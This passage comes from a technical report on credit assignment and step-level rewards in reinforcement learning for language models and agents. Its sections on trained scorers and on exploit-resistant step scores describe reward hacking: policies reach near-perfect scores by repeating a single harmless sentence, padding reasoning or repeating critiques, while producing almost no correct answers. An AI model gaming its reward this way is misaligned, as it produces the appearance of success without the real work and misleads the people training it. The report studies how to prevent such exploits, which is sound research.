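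Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Each term can serve as that token's reward, even though nobody labelled individual tokens or steps. If the scorer gives each of three tokens twice the probability that the reference does, each token's reward is log 2, or 0.69, and the total is 2.08. The logistic function converts that total into an 89% chance that the answer is right.

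PRIME keeps training the scorer during reinforcement learning, on the answers the policy has just written. If the policy starts producing wrong answers that score well, those answers soon enter the scorer's training data, labelled as wrong. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME combines the token rewards with the outcome reward and subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt as a baseline.

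Like RUDDER, PRIME spreads a final result over the steps before it, so errors in the token rewards can cancel out in the total. Yet *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no further improvement from adding sampled step labels to the outcome data. This agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding that totals can contain most of the information in step rewards.

Other methods also work without being given step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists one that labels the steps by whether the final answer was right, and another that labels them by comparing them with a reference solution.

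### The case against trained scorers

DeepSeek trained its best-known reasoning model without step-by-step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that received one rule-based reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training with GRPO raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using trained reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, records two more reasons from DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

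R1-Zero's results show that a strong base model can learn to reason without step rewards, but not how the same model would have done with them. DeepSeek still used trained reward models for general requests, where no rule could check the answer. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use risked reward hacking.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a process reward model supplies the only reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, once with each of two open scorers. The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. The Qwen scorer checks each step for mistakes, and the reward was its lowest step score.

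| Scorer | Reward after training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 3–4% at best |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, both runs reached rewards above 0.9 with fewer than 4% of answers correct. With the Qwen scorer, the policy reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps by writing the same sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because the sentence contains no mistake, even its lowest score is perfect.

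With the Skywork scorer, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions to a new set of problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after the rewording, but it was not accompanied by correct answers either.

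The experiment was a harsh test because a model this small could hardly have earned much reward by solving AIME 2024 problems, so exploiting the scorer was almost the only way to increase its reward. The test has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. A stronger policy on easier problems might have learned to solve them before it learned to exploit the scorer, but a high score from either scorer was clearly no evidence of a right answer.

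### How to make step scores harder to exploit

The way a trainer combines step scores determines which shortcuts are rewarded. If a scorer gives 0.9 to each step of a correct five-step solution, 0.9 to each of 20 harmless repetitions, and 1.0 to a single empty sentence, the repetitions get a higher total than the solution, and the empty sentence gets a higher average.

| Answer | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
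|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 20 harmless repetitions | 18 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| One empty sentence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, while using the lowest score or the product rewards saying nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes PURE, a 2025 method designed to avoid the first problem. Adding up step scores also adds up the scorer's errors, so a policy can gain from steps that are scored too high. PURE therefore makes a solution's value depend on its worst step. That rule alone would not have prevented the collapse to one empty sentence, but PURE also uses the outcome reward, which the empty sentence doesn't earn.

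Adding the outcome reward is the most common defence. If a right answer earns 1 and the step scores can add at most 0.5, every right answer earns more than every wrong one. But when all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, their outcome rewards are equal and only the step scores separate them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so a weight of 0.01 on the step scores then gives exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. On problems that the policy almost never solves, the step scores would still determine nearly all of the training. Dr GRPO omits this division, which keeps the effect of a small weight small.

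A policy can exploit a process reward even when training also tracks an outcome reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge answers and write critiques of them. Its process reward measured how closely the critiques matched human-written ones. Late in training, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the model had learned to repeat identical critiques. The researchers changed the instructions for comparing critiques to require a check for repetition first.

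Rewarding each step for the change in the estimated chance of success, rather than for the estimate itself, removes the incentive to pad a solution. An empty sentence or a repeated step does not change the chance of success, so it earns nothing if the estimates are accurate. Even if they are inaccurate, the rewards over a whole solution add up to the last estimate minus the first, which cannot exceed 1 however long the solution is. A policy could still earn almost 1 by writing a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly. If the trainer replaces the last estimate with the real result, such a solution gains nothing in total, although its early steps may still receive undeserved credit.

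### Comparing actions from the same state

Language models increasingly act over many turns, for example by searching the web or using software, so a single final result has to serve as feedback on dozens of actions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*. They conclude that final results become less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers have responded by creating signals for each step in both training and evaluation. They warn that the two kinds of signal may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case an evaluation would miss the faults in the training signal.

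Agents offer a natural comparison that written solutions rarely do, because several attempts at a task often pass through the same state. GiGPO, a 2025 method, uses this. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how it works. The agent makes a group of attempts at each task, as in GRPO. The method then finds all the steps at which the agent saw the same observation, and compares the discounted returns that followed:

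step advantage = (return from this step − mean of the matching steps) / (their standard deviation)

It adds this, with a fixed weight, to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose four attempts reach the same closed fridge. Two open it and succeed, one after 5 more steps and one after 10. The other two walk away and fail. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are 0.77, 0.60, 0 and 0. The step advantages are +1.24 and +0.73 for the two attempts that open the fridge, and −0.98 for each of the two that walk away.

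The comparison needs no critic and no extra attempts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GiGPO's published success rate was 86.7% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and 67.4% on the simulated shop WebShop, compared with 56.8%. But an observation that appears only once has nothing to be compared with, and identical observations may follow different histories. For example, an agent looking at the fridge may or may not already be holding what it needs.

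### Success potentials

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, combine all the attempts at a task into one map. Identical states become a single point, and each action is a link to the next point. The method then estimates the chance of success Φ from every point by working backwards from the goal:

Φ(s) = 0.95 × average of Φ(s′)

The average covers the next states s′, weighted by how often the attempts went to each. Φ is 1 at the goal and 0 at a failure, and the factor of 0.95 makes longer routes worth less. The credit for a step is

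log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s)

The formula comes from the 2019 method of hindsight credit assignment. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts from some state, opens a drawer in 30% of them, and succeeds in 60% of attempts after opening it. By Bayes' rule, it opened the drawer in 90% of its successful attempts from that state. Opening the drawer is therefore three times as common in successful attempts as in all attempts, the same ratio as 60% to 20%. The original method trained a second model to estimate such ratios, whereas calculating them from the map took only 0.062% of the time for each round of training.

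The exact result assumes that actions have fixed effects and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. Zhu and colleagues then compare the credits of all the actions taken from the same state and add the result to the GRPO advantage. Failed attempts also improve the map where they share states with successful ones.

An earlier 2026 method, GraphGPO, used the same kind of map but scored each state by its shortest path to the goal. Two states each three steps from the goal therefore get the same score, even if 90% of attempts succeed from one and only 10% from the other. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average in their formula with the best case, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%.

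### Turns that the agent cites itself

In open-ended research tasks, agents rarely see exactly the same page at the same point, so *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, uses the agent's own notes instead. When the record of a task grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided the key evidence. Those citations determine which turns receive extra credit.

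Because an agent could cite everything, the method checks its citations against those in other attempts at the same question. Two turns match if their searches return largely the same documents. In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally receives extra credit. It receives more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, but no extra credit if any failed attempt cites a matching turn. In a failed attempt, a cited turn receives a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn. All other turns keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

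The table gives accuracy on three tests in which models do research with a search tool. BrowseComp-Plus used a fixed collection of documents, while GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch used the open web. The models were Qwen3 on BrowseComp-Plus and Gemma 4 E4B on the other two tests.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | Self-Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 8 billion parameters | 3.6% | 27.7% | 26.1% | 40.6% |
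| BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion parameters | 10.8% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 47.0% |
| GAIA | 23.4% | 34.3% | 13.3% | 39.2% |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 4.0% | 11.3% | 12.0% | 16.7% |

On GAIA, GiGPO did worse than both GRPO and the untrained model. One likely reason is that it needs identical observations, which are rare on the open web.

Part of Self-Credit's gain comes from the summaries, which let the agent work longer. A method that summarised without citations reached 32.1% and 36.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, so citations and the checks on them probably account for another 8 to 10 points. Replacing the cited turns with random ones lowered accuracy to 32.5% and 38.6%. Removing the stronger penalty for repeated failures lowered it even more, and the smaller model then kept searching without settling on an answer. The test has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, but the results are averages over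 three training runs.

### Rubrics for each transition

All these methods need at least one success in the group. If every attempt fails, every success potential on the map is at its minimum, and Self-Credit multiplies an advantage of zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is early in training in *TRCA*. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts still carried useful information, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

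Their method uses a rubric, a list of conditions that a language model writes for each type of task before training. The conditions cover finding relevant evidence, completing required operations, and taking invalid actions. The method checks every transition from one state to the next against the list, without calling a judge model during training. For example, an agent might earn credit for finding the cup it has to heat, and more for putting it in the microwave.

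TRCA applies all three defences against exploitation. It adds the outcome reward, limits the total that each kind of condition can contribute at a step, and takes most of its step reward from conditions that the attempt meets for the first time. This first-time reward is the change in a potential that rises with the number of conditions met, so each condition is rewarded only once. But the potential does not return to zero at the end, so a failed attempt keeps the reward it has collected, and the guarantee for exact shaping does not apply. A smaller part of the reward is given whenever a transition meets a condition, even if the attempt has met it before. Dropping that part lowered success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%, so some repeated feedback seems to help.

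TRCA's early gains fit the argument about failed groups. On one type of ALFWorld task, TRCA reached 69.2% success after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO had reached 46.7% after 6,400. On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TRCA averaged 45.4%, compared with 42.1% for GiGPO. Writing a useful rubric requires knowing what counts as progress, which is easier for household chores than for research.

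The final test can also provide the conditions for step-by-step rewards. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the program that judges success into its individual checks and credits an action only if it demonstrably affected one of them. It also limits the size of this correction, so that it can't outweigh the final result by much.

### How large the gains are

The next table gives success rates with the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as each paper reports them.

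| Study | Test | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | ALFWorld | 71.1% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ALFWorld | 77.9% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | WebShop | 64.1% | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | WebShop | 71.4% | 65.0% | 78.4% |

Both new methods clearly beat GRPO, but the table can't show which of the two is better, because GRPO's result on WebShop differs between sources. It is 64.1% in one paper, 71.4% in the other and 56.8% in the figures published with GiGPO. That spread of almost 15 points is larger than most differences between the recent methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model, for example, success potentials beat GiGPO by only 0.4 points on WebShop.

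Longer training can also close much of the gap. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained agents for up to 300 updates and selected the best version of each. Agents given credit only for whole attempts then reached 85.9% on ALFWorld, well above GRPO's published 72.8%. Agents given credit only through step comparisons reached 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%. The paper's own method, which relies more on step comparisons when the agent's response was unusual for that attempt, reached 96.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that credit for steps works best as a supplement to credit for the final result.

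The best reward density also depends on the size of the model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared several rewards on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent must plan a trip that meets many requirements. Smaller models did best when the reward changed in stages during training, while a 7-billion-parameter model did best with the dense reward throughout. A reward given only for complete success was competitive but not the best at any size.

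Training with the dense reward made the larger model much less accurate on other kinds of information-seeking task than it had been before reinforcement learning. A reward of intermediate density preserved the model's abilities on those tasks and did nearly as well on travel planning. A designer who looked only at the travel results would have chosen the dense reward.

### A teacher that scores every token

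On-policy distillation produces a denser signal than any of these methods. A student that copies a stronger model's solutions, as in ordinary distillation, gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation the student writes the solution, and the stronger model, called the teacher, reads it and scores every token:

reward for a token = log [ p_teacher(token) / p_student(token) ]

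Both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.79. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is +1.79. These rewards identify the token at which the student departed from what the teacher would have written, even if every answer in the group is wrong. The teacher only has to process the text, which is much faster than generating its own solution.

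The average of this reward is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher, which measures how much their probabilities differ. This average is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. A student therefore can't reach this maximum by writing empty sentences or repeating itself endlessly, unless the teacher would do the same.

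On-policy distillation can take far less computation than reinforcement learning. Alibaba compared the two in its 2025 technical report on the Qwen3 models, using a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher can add abilities that pass/fail training does not.

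Those hours do not include training the teacher, which someone has to do first by other means. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, because the reward measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. The teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide to recovering from an error that the teacher would never have made. The method needs access to those probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their strongest models. In its simplest form, it also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.
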